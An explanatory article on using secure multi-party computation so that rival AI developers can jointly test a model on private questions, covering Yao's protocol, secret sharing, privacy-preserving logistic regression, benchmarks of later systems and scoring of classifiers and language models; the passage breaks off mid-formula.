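# Secure multi-party computation for joint audits of AI models by rival developers

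## What do rival developers want to check without showing each other?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs without learning anything beyond its output. The theory dates from the 1980s, and organisations have since used it to run auctions, look for tax fraud and compile pay statistics without showing each other their data. Companies that build AI models have the same need for privacy when they want to test one another's systems for dangerous abilities.

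Suppose developer A, the model owner, has a large language model whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Developer B, the test owner, has 500 unpublished questions that probe whether a model could help someone carry out, say, a biological attack. Both want to know how many questions A's model gets right. B would learn whether a competitor is about to release something hazardous, and A would get a result that outsiders find harder to dismiss than A's own tests.

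A will refuse to send B the weights, because anyone with a copy has the product and can run it, pass it on or train away its safeguards. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the copy problem: once someone shares information, usually no technical barrier limits what the recipient does with it.

B could send A the questions instead, but B has its own reason to refuse. If the questions end up in A's training data, A's next model will score differently on them even if its abilities have not changed, and B will have lost a test that took experts months to write. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe this as AI companies "teaching to the test". Some questions about weapons are also hazardous in themselves.

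The usual workarounds don't help much. A could keep the weights on its own servers and let B send questions over the internet, as customers do, but then A could read all 500 questions. Or both could hand everything to an outside auditor. The auditor would then know more than either company, and somebody would have to watch the auditor, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

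Beers and Toner report a trial close to this case. Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, supplied biology questions, on terms meant to keep each side's asset hidden from the other. Both used public stand-ins (the old model GPT-2 and an open dataset called CAMEL Biology), so the trial put no real secret at risk. It relied on a hardware enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, for privacy rather than on MPC. The institute also doesn't sell models, so a competitor in its place would have much more to gain from seeing the other side's asset.

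### The ideal referee

Suppose A and B had a referee whom both trusted completely. A hands over the weights, and B hands over the questions with the answer key. The referee runs the test, announces "412 out of 500" and forgets everything else. MPC is meant to produce the same result without a referee, by having the parties exchange messages. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* describes the standard cryptographers apply, which is that running the protocol should be "just as good" as going to the referee.

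The parties have to agree in advance on the exact calculation the referee would perform. This is the agreed function, which cryptographers call the functionality. The final output is everything the function releases, including any side values that accompany the score.

The idea goes back to a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), solved it for fortunes of one to ten million. In his solution, Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million. Alice has published an encryption key and kept the matching decryption key private.

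1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it with Alice's key to get *k*, and sends Alice the number *k* − *j* + 1.
2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent. The *j*-th result is Bob's *x*, but all ten look equally random to Alice, so she cannot tell which it is.
3. Alice divides each result by a random prime and keeps the remainders. She leaves the first *i* remainders alone, adds one to each of the others, and sends Bob the list along with the prime.
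4. Bob looks only at the *j*-th entry. If it equals the remainder of *x*, Alice left it alone, so *i* is at least *j*. If it is one too high, Bob is richer. He tells Alice which.

Bob learns nothing from the other nine entries because he doesn't know what they were before Alice altered some of them. The method is unwieldy for large ranges, since the list needs one entry for every possible fortune. Yao therefore also proved that two parties can privately compute any function with a yes-or-no answer. The number of bits they exchange grows in proportion to the size of the circuit that computes the function, meaning its number of elementary logical operations, which is enormous for a language model.

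Five years later, *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) extended the result to any number of parties and any efficient computation. Its definition explicitly includes the referee as an extra trusted party who takes everyone's secret input, runs the agreed program in private and announces the result. Later protocols often work on secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that add up to a secret but individually reveal nothing about it.

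### What a dishonest party can do

The protection a protocol gives depends on how badly the parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows every step but keeps all the messages it receives and studies them afterwards. Goldreich and colleagues compare such a party to a voter who doesn't want to falsify an election but would still like to know who voted for whom. A malicious party may do anything, including sending malformed messages, lying about intermediate results or quitting halfway.

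The 1987 theorem holds for any number of semi-honest parties, or for malicious parties who make up fewer than half of the total. It doesn't cover two developers if one is malicious, because one is half of two. Other protocols do cover this case, but in general they cannot guarantee fairness, so a cheating developer may obtain the score and break off before the other receives it. This is probably tolerable for an audit, since the honest developer at least notices that the other has quit.

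Collusion becomes a problem when more than two parties take part, such as when several developers audit one another or two developers rent outside servers to run the computation. A protocol that is safe against any one curious participant can fail against two who compare the messages they received, so a security claim is of little use without the number of colluders the protocol can withstand.

Cryptographers prove that messages give nothing away by an argument called simulation. Fienberg, Hall and Nardi (2011), in *Achieving Both Valid and Secure Logistic Regression Analysis on Aggregated Data*, set it out compactly for semi-honest parties. A party's "view" consists of its own input, its own random choices and every message it receives. For the test owner B this is

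view(B) = (questions, *r*, *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ)

where *r* records B's random choices and the *m*'s are the messages. The protocol is secure against B if some efficient program, given only B's questions and the final output, can generate fake views that no efficient test can tell apart from real ones. B could run that program alone, without ever contacting A. So whatever B can work out from the real messages, B could have worked out from the questions and the score.

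Fienberg and colleagues also give an example of an insecure protocol. Everyone sends their data to party 1, who does the calculation and sends back the answer. The answer is correct, but the messages party 1 receives are the other parties' data, which no program could generate from only party 1's own input and the result.

A protocol can be proven secure and still let a party learn whatever the output implies. Goldreich and colleagues say that their protocol keeps only the privacy that the result has not "betrayed". If two players compute a sum, each can subtract its own number to get the other's. If the function prints all the inputs, the privacy condition holds but protects nothing. In the audit, if A's model got a perfect score on multiple-choice questions, B, who has the answer key, would know how it answered every one. Such inferences are output leakage, and a stronger protocol does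 not reduce them. Fienberg and colleagues say that their method deals with leakage from the computation and that leakage from the output is a different problem.

### Three secrets and three questions

The test method can be a secret too, along with the weights and the test data. How B questions the model and decides which answers count as dangerous may be worth as much as the questions themselves, and A could learn from it what to train against. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could see the evaluation code in the trial with the UK institute. OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the software, was working on features to keep such code private.

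A method is hard to keep secret in MPC because the parties agree on the function and so normally know what it is. B could in principle enter the method as another private input to a general-purpose program. But A would then be approving a calculation it cannot inspect, which might output pieces of the weights. A would need a limit on what the program may release before it could sensibly agree.

An audit between rivals has to answer three questions, and an answer to one of them says very little about the others.

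- **Is the computation private?** The messages should reveal nothing beyond the final output. MPC answers this question.
- **Are the inputs genuine?** A might enter a tamer model than the one it sells, and B might enter questions chosen to embarrass A. Yao already saw that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if it held a different value.
- **Is the output safe to release?** This depends on the agreed function and on what each side already knows.

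Bluemke and colleagues make the same distinctions, which they call input privacy, input verification and output privacy. They use a letter as an example. The envelope provides input privacy by keeping strangers from reading the letter, the signature provides input verification by showing who sent it, and the writer protects output privacy by leaving out sensitive things. The envelope alone doesn't protect against a forged letter or one that tells the recipient too much.

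### The Boston wage-gap study

Employers in Boston faced a similar problem. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local businesses, wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women from real payroll data. Employers compete for staff and regard their pay data as confidential. According to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (2018), no third party would at first accept the risk of holding the raw figures.

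*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that computer scientists at Boston University built, simple enough to run in a web browser. Each employer adds a random number, called a mask, to each of its pay totals. The university receives the masked totals and adds them up. The Council receives the masks, encrypted so that only it can read them, and adds those up. Subtracting the sum of the masks from the sum of the masked totals gives the true total for all employers, without either institution seeing any single employer's figures.

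The study grew from 69 employers with 112,629 employees in 2016 to 114 employers with 166,705 employees in 2017, about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce (Boston Women's Workforce Council, 2018). The Council published average pay and pay gaps by gender, race and job category. Women earned $73,327 on average and men $97,062, or 76 cents to the dollar. Women in service jobs earned 57 cents for each dollar men earned, while women in administrative support earned slightly more than men. Black women earned 52 cents and Hispanic women 49 cents for each dollar that a white man earned. Data collection continues, and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations and a gender gap of 12 cents in 2025.

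The study is a real success for MPC, but it relied on more than cryptography. The protocol assumes that the parties are semi-honest and that the university and the Council never collude. If they did collude, they could unmask every employer's figures. Lapets and colleagues defend the non-collusion assumption by arguing that both institutions wanted the study to succeed and would have faced legal trouble over leaked data. They also suggest a new kind of contract, a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties. The protocol does not verify that an employer's figures are true, and one malformed entry ruins the total. The browser form warns users about odd-looking numbers, but mistakes are hard to find once the figures are masked. The software will not compute a total for fewer than five contributors, but the designers acknowledge in the 2016 account that they had not measured how much the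 totals leak.

Rival AI developers would start from a worse position than the employers did. Boston University had a reputation to protect and no use for a bank's payroll, whereas A and B each have an obvious use for the other's secret. Pooling also protected the employers, because a total of 114 payrolls reveals little about any one of them. An audit between A and B has only two contributors, and B already knows everything that went into the score except A's model.

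## How can a logistic regression be fitted so that only the result is revealed?

The Boston study only required addition. Most statistical methods also multiply and divide, and many repeat a calculation until the answer stops changing. Each intermediate number gives the parties another chance to learn about one another's data. Fienberg and colleagues chose logistic regression, a simple method that has all of these steps, and designed a protocol in which the parties see almost none of the intermediate numbers.

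Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several known quantities, called features. Suppose developers A and B both keep records of attempts to trick their models into giving dangerous answers. Each record lists features of the attempt, such as its length and language, and whether the model complied. By pooling their records, the developers could learn more reliably which features predict a successful attempt, but neither wants the other to see how its model fails.

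### What ordinary fitting exposes

Write xᵢ for the features of record *i* and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 or 0. The model is

P(yᵢ = 1) = σ(xᵢ·β), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here β is a list of coefficients, one per feature, and xᵢ·β is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88. With a coefficient of 0.3, one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds of a "yes" by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

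No formula gives the best β directly. Newton's method starts with a guess and improves it round by round, using two quantities:

gradient: g = Σ xᵢ (yᵢ − σ(xᵢ·β))

Hessian: H = −Σ σ(xᵢ·β) (1 − σ(xᵢ·β)) xᵢxᵢᵀ

update: β_new = β − H⁻¹g

The gradient measures how strongly the prediction errors still correlate with each feature, and it is zero at the best fit. The Hessian is a square table of numbers showing how quickly the gradient changes as β changes.

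Both are sums over records, so when A and B hold different records, each can compute its own part. In an obvious protocol, the parties add their parts by secure summation, much as the Boston employers did, announce the totals and each update β. *"Secure" Log-Linear and Logistic Regression Analysis of Distributed Databases* (2006), by Fienberg and others, builds on secure summation, and Fienberg and colleagues later list it among the methods that share intermediate values. Slavkovic, Nardi and Tibbits (2007) followed with a "secure" version of Newton's method, but Tao, Peng and colleagues write in *EVA-S2PLoR* (2025) that it lacks a rigorous security proof.

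With only two parties, B can subtract its own contribution from the announced totals to get A's. If the first guess is β = 0, every predicted probability is ½ and the Hessian is −¼ Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, so B learns the sums of squares and cross-products of all A's features. Each later round weights the records differently and gives B new equations. With 20 features, a round reveals 20 numbers from the gradient and 210 from the Hessian. Six rounds therefore reveal 1,380 numbers, more than the 1,260 values in A's whole dataset if A has 60 records. B might not be able to solve the equations for A's data, but A has no guarantee of that.

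Hospitals can use a method called GLORE to fit a shared regression by exchanging such summaries instead of patient records. Ghavamipour, Turkmen and Jiang (2021), in *Privacy-preserving Logistic Regression with Secret Sharing*, warn that the summaries could leak sensitive data.

*Providing Accurate Models across Private Partitioned Data* (2017) distinguishes three ways the data may be split between parties. In a horizontal partition, the parties hold the same variables for different individuals. In a vertical partition, they hold different variables for the same individuals. A complex partition mixes the two. Fienberg and colleagues handle all three by having every party enter a table the size of the pooled dataset, with zeros wherever it has no data, so that the tables add up to the pooled dataset.

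### Arithmetic on secret shares

The protocol keeps the intermediate quantities as secret shares. For example, the shares could be numbers from 0 to 96, added modulo 97, so that 97 counts as 0 and 100 counts as 3. To share the number 6 between two parties, the protocol gives party 1 a random number from 0 to 96, say 40. Party 2 then gets 63, because 40 + 63 = 103, which counts as 6. In the same way, 9 might become (20, 86). Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, whatever the secret is.

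The parties can add shared values without exchanging messages. Party 1 adds its shares to get 60, and party 2 adds its own to get 149, which is 52 modulo 97. These are valid shares of the sum, because 60 + 52 = 112, which is 15 modulo 97.

Multiplication is harder because every share of one number has to meet every share of the other:

6 × 9 = (40 + 63)(20 + 86) = 40·20 + 63·86 + 40·86 + 63·20

Modulo 97 the four products are 24, 83, 45 and 96, which add up to 248 = 54. Party 1 can compute the 24 alone and party 2 can compute the 83 alone. The other two are cross terms, which need a share from each side. If party 2 simply learned that 40·86 is 45, it could divide by its own 86 to recover 40, add its 63 and find the secret 6. So the parties mask the cross terms:

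1. Party 2 encrypts its 86 and sends it to party 1. The encryption is homomorphic, meaning that party 1 can do arithmetic on the hidden number without being able to read it.
2. Party 1 multiplies the hidden number by 40, adds a random mask of 30 and sends the result back. Party 2 decrypts 45 + 30 = 75. Party 1 keeps −30, which is 67. The two numbers are now shares of the cross term, because 67 + 75 = 142 = 45.
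3. They swap roles for 63·20. Party 2 adds a random 50, party 1 decrypts 96 + 50 = 146 = 49, and party 2 keeps −50 = 47.
4. Party 1 adds up 24 + 67 + 49 = 140 = 43. Party 2 adds up 83 + 75 + 47 = 205 = 11.

The shares 43 and 11 add up to 54, and neither party has seen 6, 9 or 54. The result is again a pair of shares, so the parties can use it directly in the next calculation. They can chain millions of such steps and exchange their shares only at the end, to reveal the final β. With more than two parties, every pair must compute cross terms, so the work grows with the square of the number of parties.

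Real protocols use a far larger modulus and handle fractions by scaling them up and rounding them to whole numbers. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (De Cock, Dowsley and colleagues, 2020) uses 64-bit numbers with 12 bits for the fraction. Multiplying two of these numbers gives a product with 24 fractional bits, which the parties must cut back to 12. Their shortcut for doing this is almost always off by at most one in the last bit, but about once in 2⁵¹ times it produces a completely random number. Over seven billion multiplications, the chance of this happening even once is about three in a million.

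### Dividing without division

Newton's method divides by the Hessian, and division on shares is much more expensive than multiplication. Fienberg and colleagues avoid it with a classical trick. To find 1/*a*, start from a small guess *x* and repeat

x_new = x(2 − ax)

For *a* = 4 and a first guess of 0.1, this gives 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, approaching 0.25. The relative error squares at each step, from 0.6 to 0.36 to 0.13, so a decent guess quickly becomes very accurate.

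The same recipe inverts a matrix A. The parties keep two matrices, X and M, and repeat

X_new = 2X − XM, M_new = 2M − M²

starting from X = I/c and M = A/c, where I is the identity matrix. X approaches the inverse of A, and M approaches I. The constant *c* has to be large enough for the repetition to converge, and A's largest eigenvalue is one suitable choice. Fienberg and colleagues use the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is at least as large. Each party can add up its own shares of the diagonal without sending a message.

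A full inversion in every round would still be slow, since the Hessian changes whenever β does. But σ(1 − σ) can never exceed ¼, so ¼XᵀX, where X now stands for the table of all features, is an upper bound on the size of the Hessian. The parties can use this bound in every round instead:

β_new = β + 4(XᵀX)⁻¹g

XᵀX doesn't depend on β, so it only has to be inverted once. The method takes shorter steps than Newton's and therefore needs more rounds, especially when many predictions are close to 0 or 1. For example, at a predicted probability of 0.95, σ(1 − σ) is 0.0475, about a fifth of the bound of 0.25. But every round makes progress towards the best fit without overshooting it.

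### Two ways to compute the sigmoid

The sigmoid contains an exponential and a division, so sums and products alone can't compute it exactly. Yao's general method could compute it as a circuit, but Fienberg and colleagues thought this would take too much computation and offered two approximations instead.

One method estimates the sigmoid σ(a) by counting. σ(a) is the probability that a random number from the logistic distribution is at most *a*, so the parties draw L such numbers in advance and use the fraction that are at most *a* as the estimate. Each comparison is a case of the millionaires' problem. If party 1 holds a₁ and party 2 holds a₂, where *a* = a₁ + a₂, then *a* is at least a drawn number *z* exactly when a₁ is at least z − a₂, and each party knows one side of that inequality. The comparison gives each party a random-looking bit, and the two bits differ if *a* is at least *z*.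 The parties turn these bits into shares of the count with a few more secure multiplications.

Under a standard bound, the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε anywhere on the curve is at most 2e^(−2Lε²). With 95 percent probability, the largest error is below 0.14 for L = 100 and below 0.061 for L = 500. Getting it below 0.01 would take about 18,400 samples. The method is slow because every record needs L comparisons in every round. For 50,000 records and L = 500, that makes 25 million comparisons per round, each needing roughly one encryption for every bit of the numbers compared. At 5,000 encryptions per second, even a single encryption per comparison would make a round last almost an hour and a half.

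The alternative uses only sums and products. The slope of the sigmoid at any point is σ(1 − σ), so the parties can compute it from the sigmoid's value there. At β = 0 every record has σ = ½. When β changes, the parties compute the change in each record's xᵢ·β and update σ in *k* small steps, each time adding the slope times the step size. This is Euler's method for solving differential equations. For a move from *a* = 0 to *a* = 1, one step gives 0.750, five steps give 0.736 and ten give 0.733, compared with the true value of 0.731.

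This approximation costs only *k* multiplications or so per record. It also makes the protocol portable, since any MPC scheme that can add and multiply can run nearly all of it. With Euler steps, the whole procedure is short:

1. Set β to 0 and every record's σ to ½, and compute shares of (XᵀX)⁻¹.
2. Compute shares of the change Δ = 4(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − σ) and add them to the shares of β.
3. Update every record's σ with *k* Euler steps.
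4. Test whether the last change was negligible, and reveal only yes or no. If no, go back to step 2.
5. Exchange the shares of β and add them up.

### Why the number of rounds is part of the output

Step 4 creates a problem for the security proof. The simulating program has to fake everything a party saw, including a "continue" after every round but the last and a "stop" at the end. If the real run took 14 rounds, a program given only β cannot determine that it should write 13 "continues" before the "stop". The matrix inversion has the same problem because it also runs until it converges.

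Fienberg and colleagues solve this by changing the agreed function so that its final output is β, the number of rounds and the number of inversion steps. The program can then write the right sequence, and the proof works. This leaks nothing more than the original protocol did, since the parties could count the rounds anyway. But the amended function openly releases two extra numbers that depend on everybody's data. For instance, inversion takes longer when two features in the pooled data nearly duplicate each other, so A can learn something about B's records from a slow inversion.

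Later protocols avoid revealing how many rounds the data required. De Cock and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance because stopping early would leak information, citing the logistic regression protocol. Ghavamipour and colleagues drop the convergence check for the same reason. The parties then have to choose the number of rounds without seeing the pooled data. De Cock and colleagues used 10 rounds for one genetic dataset and 223 for another, so a bad guess could leave the fit unfinished or waste most of the computation.

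### The test on household data

Fienberg and colleagues tried both approximations on an extract from the Current Population Survey, which covers slightly more than 50,000 US households. They predicted whether a household's income exceeded $50,000. They divided the data between two parties but ran the protocol in a simulator, so the experiment measures accuracy, not how long the protocol would take between two real organisations. For each value of L, they ran the comparison version 100 times and averaged the coefficients, because its result depends on the random draws.

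| Coefficient | Exact | L = 100 | L = 500 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.3218 | 0.3276 | 0.3265 | 0.3058 | 0.3172 |
| Number in household | 0.9802 | 0.9916 | 0.9881 | 0.9259 | 0.9601 |
| Sex | −0.2763 | −0.2802 | −0.2792 | −0.2613 | −0.2712 |
| Age (first coefficient) | −4.6178 | −3.9701 | −3.9400 | −3.6202 | −3.8011 |

Most of the coefficients are close enough for practical purposes. The education coefficient is off by about 1.5 percent both with L = 500 and with k = 10. The age coefficient is much less accurate, at −3.94 instead of −4.62. The exact value multiplies the odds of a high income by about 0.010, while the approximate value multiplies them by 0.019, nearly twice as much.

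More samples would probably not fix this. Going from L = 100 to L = 500 halved the spread between runs, from 0.35 to 0.16, but didn't bring the average any closer to the exact value. The Euler version misses in the same direction. A plausible explanation is that both versions use the fixed bound on the Hessian, and the short steps had not reached the best fit when the runs stopped. Two developers running the protocol in a real audit would have no exact values to compare with, so they would need to test their settings on public data first.

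Ghavamipour and colleagues found that inaccurate coefficients can still predict as well as accurate ones. On a study of low birth weight, their most accurate protocol gave −2.2074 for a coefficient that was −2.2075 in ordinary regression. A version that replaced the sigmoid with a simple polynomial gave −3.15, but it still classified 64.6 percent of the test cases correctly, no worse than ordinary regression. An approximation may therefore be good enough for an audit that publishes only a success rate, but it could mislead readers if the audit publishes the coefficients as findings.

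### What the protocol takes for granted

The security proof covers only semi-honest parties and leaves aside what β itself reveals.

The protocol also assumes that when A and B hold different features of the same events, row 17 of A's table describes the same event as row 17 of B's. Fienberg and colleagues do not solve this matching problem, and they warn that matching errors can distort the estimates. Numbered test questions would be easy to match, but two companies' logs of the same attacker's attempts would not, and matching the logs could itself reveal which attempts each company had noticed.

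Finally, the protocol's security depends on its encryption. Fienberg and colleagues assume that no party can quickly solve certain hard mathematical problems, such as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption method. But Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. The US standards agency NIST has since published post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand such computers. An MPC protocol is safe from quantum computers only if its own encryption is post-quantum.

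An audit would be exposed to this risk for years, because a party that kept its old messages could read them if someone later broke the encryption. By then A's weights might have little commercial value, but B's questions about biological weapons could be just as hazardous as before.

In some MPC schemes, the security of the computation itself doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. Random shares reveal nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The protocol uses encryption only for the cross terms, and two well-known methods avoid it.

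One option is to add a third computing party. In the three-party scheme that Ghavamipour and colleagues use, each secret is split into three shares, one per party, and each party passes its share to a neighbour. When two secrets are multiplied, each of the nine partial products can then be computed by a party that holds both factors. The parties refresh their shares with new random numbers before and after each multiplication, and the scheme protects the secrets as long as no two parties collude.

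The other way is a trusted dealer, who hands out random numbers in advance and never sees any data. The dealer picks random *a* and *b*, computes c = ab and gives the two parties shares of all three. Modulo 97, these might be 70, 31 and 36. To multiply 6 by 9, the parties jointly reveal 6 − 70 = 33 and 9 − 31 = 75, which look random because 70 and 31 are. They then compute shares of

c + 33b + 75a + 33·75 = 36 + 53 + 12 + 50 = 151 = 54

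Each such triple is used for only one multiplication. De Cock and colleagues use this method, and in their proof the fake messages have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, so security does not depend on limits to anyone's computing power. The simplest protocol in *Online Efficient Secure Logistic Regression based on Function Secret Sharing* (Liu, Cui and Chen, 2023) also relies only on random masks, but a more accurate version compares numbers with special keys that are secure only against parties with limited computing power.

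A and B can't drop the assumption, since two parties without outside help can't compute every function with unconditional security. A government institute might be a suitable dealer, as it would see neither the weights nor the questions. A and B would still have to trust it, because if it told B the value of *a*, B could work out A's secret from the revealed difference. The shares also have to be sent over private channels, which in practice usually means encrypting them, preferably with a post-quantum method.

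### How fast later protocols are

Most of the progress since 2011 has come from computing multiplications and sigmoids more efficiently. De Cock and colleagues replace the sigmoid curve with three straight pieces: 0 below −½, 1 above ½ and a slope in between. The parties can tell which piece applies from a few bits of the hidden number. On a fast local network, their protocol trained a model on 179 breast cancer patients, with 12,634 gene measurements each, in 26.9 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the triples. The training used more than seven billion secure multiplications and lost no accuracy compared with the same training on unprotected data. SecureML, a two-server system from 2017 that was previously the fastest, took 50 seconds on the same machines.

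*Hawk* (Saleem and Naveed, 2024) precomputes the sigmoid for every possible input and stores the values in a secret-shared lookup table. Each table is safe for only one lookup, so full protection requires a huge number of tables. A faster variant reuses tables but reveals something about which entries the servers look up. Saleem and Naveed prove a limit on this leak, but the original protocol was meant to prevent any leakage from the computation. Their logistic regression runs up to nine times as fast as SecureML's.

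Liu and colleagues timed ordinary and secure training on 500,000 records with 100 features. Ordinary training took 8 seconds, and secure training took 89 to 188 seconds, depending on the approximation of the sigmoid. The fastest approximation, a single straight line, gave the least accurate model. They also found that speeding up the online part, which uses the private data, can increase the total time. With 100,000 records and 1,000 features, their protocol cut the online part from 33 seconds to 12, but the total rose from 113 seconds to 255 because the random numbers took longer to prepare.

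The network can affect speed more than the arithmetic does. Tao and colleagues compared their own protocol, EVA-S2PLoR, with three established systems on a large set of handwritten digit images. They simulated the parties on a single machine, with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds for a local network and 40 milliseconds for a long-distance one.

| System | Local network (seconds) | Long-distance network (seconds) | Rounds of messages |
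|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.19 | – | – |
| EVA-S2PLoR | 37 | 1,564 | 32,830 |
| SecretFlow | 84 | 3,392 | 81,850 |
| CrypTen | 132 | 22,084 | 547,829 |
| FATE | 10,778 | 12,609 | 45,585 |

Over the long distance, almost all of CrypTen's running time is network delay, since 547,829 rounds at 40 milliseconds each take 21,900 seconds, or about six hours. Two developers could avoid most of this delay by putting their machines in the same building. FATE is slow even on a local network because it computes on encrypted numbers. EVA-S2PLoR is the fastest, but part of its security case rests on a weaker definition of security, which allows an attacker to narrow down the range of a private value as long as the remaining range is "acceptable". Rivals would have to agree on how wide an acceptable range is.

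Bandwidth also affects training time. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports that training a small neural network among three computing parties took about 20 minutes on a 5-gigabit connection and 45 minutes on a 1-gigabit connection.

Nearly all of these times are for semi-honest parties. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection against cheating slows a computation, although its task is generating artificial genetic data rather than fitting a regression. With three parties simulated on one machine, the largest run on breast cancer data took 117 seconds against semi-honest parties and 4,800 seconds against malicious ones. Across all the runs, the added protection made the computation roughly 40 to 50 times slower.

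## How does the method carry over to testing one company's model on another's data?

Testing a model takes the same steps as fitting one with the regression protocol. The parties split their inputs into secret shares, add and multiply on the shares, and open a single result at the end. In the regression, A and B entered records of the same kind, and the result was a model. In an audit, A instead enters an existing model as its private input, and B enters test items and an answer key. The agreed function runs the model on the items and counts the correct answers.

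Testing avoids one problem with fitting, that of releasing a number of rounds that depends on the data, because a trained classifier performs the same steps on every input.

The parties can't run a model on secret shares without knowing its structure, such as the number and size of its layers. The method therefore hides the model's weights but normally reveals its design, which a rival could learn from. Both sides also know how many test items there are.

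### Scoring a classifier on shares

Suppose A sells a classifier that sorts prompts into three classes (harmless, suspicious and dangerous), and B has 500 prompts with the correct labels. The procedure below follows the accuracy protocol in *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022), but spells out how to choose the highest-scoring class.

1. A splits every weight into shares, and B splits every prompt and label.
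2. The parties run the model on the shares. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Between layers, many networks replace negative numbers with zero. The parties do this with a secure comparison, which gives them shares of a 1 or a 0, and then multiply by that hidden bit.
3. The last layer produces one score per class. The parties find the highest score by further secure comparisons.
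4. They subtract the hidden label from the predicted class and test whether the difference is zero. This gives them shares of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
5. Each party adds up its shares over all the prompts, and they exchange the two sums to open the total.

Step 3 works like a knockout tournament. If classes 1 and 2 have scores s₁ and s₂, the comparison gives shares of a bit *b*, which is 1 if s₁ is higher. The parties then compute

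winning score = s₂ + b(s₁ − s₂), winning class = 2 + b(1 − 2)

and compare the winner with class 3. Neither party sees *b*, so neither knows who is ahead. Classifiers often turn their scores into probabilities at the end, but the parties can skip that because it doesn't change which score is highest.

A small example of step 5 uses three prompts and again counts modulo 97. A might hold the shares 58, 12 and 71, and B the shares 40, 85 and 27. The pairs add up to 98, 97 and 98, which reduce to 1, 0 and 1 and stand for correct, wrong and correct. A's shares sum to 141, which reduces to 44, and B's sum to 152, which reduces to 55. Adding 44 and 55 gives 99, which reduces to 2. Both parties learn that the filter got two prompts right, but they can't tell from their shares which two.

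If A and B do the computing themselves, A can save work by not splitting its weights into shares. To multiply a weight *w* by a hidden number with shares h₁ (held by A) and h₂ (held by B), A computes w·h₁ alone, and only w·h₂ requires an exchange of messages. If they rent outside servers instead, A has to split its weights into shares too, because no server may see them.

The agreed function also has to specify who receives the result. In PrivFair, the servers send their final shares only to the investigator who supplied the test data. Two rivals would probably both insist on receiving the score.

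### Scoring a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token a score for how well it would continue the text. If B's questions have answers labelled A to D, the parties need only the scores of those four letters after the question. They find the letter with the highest score and compare it with the hidden key, exactly as for a classifier with four classes.

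When the answers are whole phrases, the parties have to work out how likely the model is to write each one. For a candidate answer with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, this is

log P(answer) = Σₜ [ zₜ(wₜ) − log Σᵥ exp zₜ(v) ]

where zₜ(v) is the score of token *v* at position *t*. The second term makes the probabilities of all the tokens add up to one, and it requires an exponential and a logarithm on shares.

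The tokens are B's secret, so the parties must also pick out the right score without A learning which one it is. B can enter a list of zeros with a single 1 in the right place. The parties multiply each entry by the matching score and add up the products, which leaves only the right score. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this simple method takes 50,257 multiplications per position. B should also pad its questions to a common length so that A can't see how long each one is.

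Language models contain several curved functions that, like the sigmoid, MPC can only approximate. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared approximations of GeLU, a curve that many models apply between layers. On inputs from −10 to 10, a simple quadratic was off by 2.37 on average. A more elaborate approximation was off by 0.0013 but required about five times as much communication. With a poor approximation, B would be testing a different model from the one A sells. The parties can check for this by comparing the model's answers to public questions with and without MPC.

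Free-text answers are harder to score. The model generates one token at a time, and each new token has to stay secret-shared as it is fed back in as input. Stopping when the answer ends would reveal its length, so the parties have to fix a length in advance and ignore anything after the hidden end. A second language model, the judge model, then has to grade the answer while both the question and the answer remain secret-shared. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so the parties may also have to convert the hidden answer into the judge's tokens.

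The judge could be a public model that both sides accept. This takes less communication, because multiplying a share by a publicly known weight requires no messages, but A could study the judge and train its model to score well with it. If B supplies a private judge instead, A can't inspect what the judge does with the answers from A's model. A can limit the risk by agreeing only to a function that takes a single yes or no from the judge for each question and reveals only the total.

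### One model on one private test

The early systems tested models for discrimination. Such tests depend on sensitive facts about people, and companies want to keep their models secret. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) proposed a way for a regulator to certify a company's model without seeing it. Users split their sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, between the company and the regulator so that neither can read them. The regulator sees the rest of the users' data.

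The protocol then checks whether the model treats two groups similarly enough:

min( P(yes | group 1) / P(yes | group 0), P(yes | group 0) / P(yes | group 1) ) ≥ p/100

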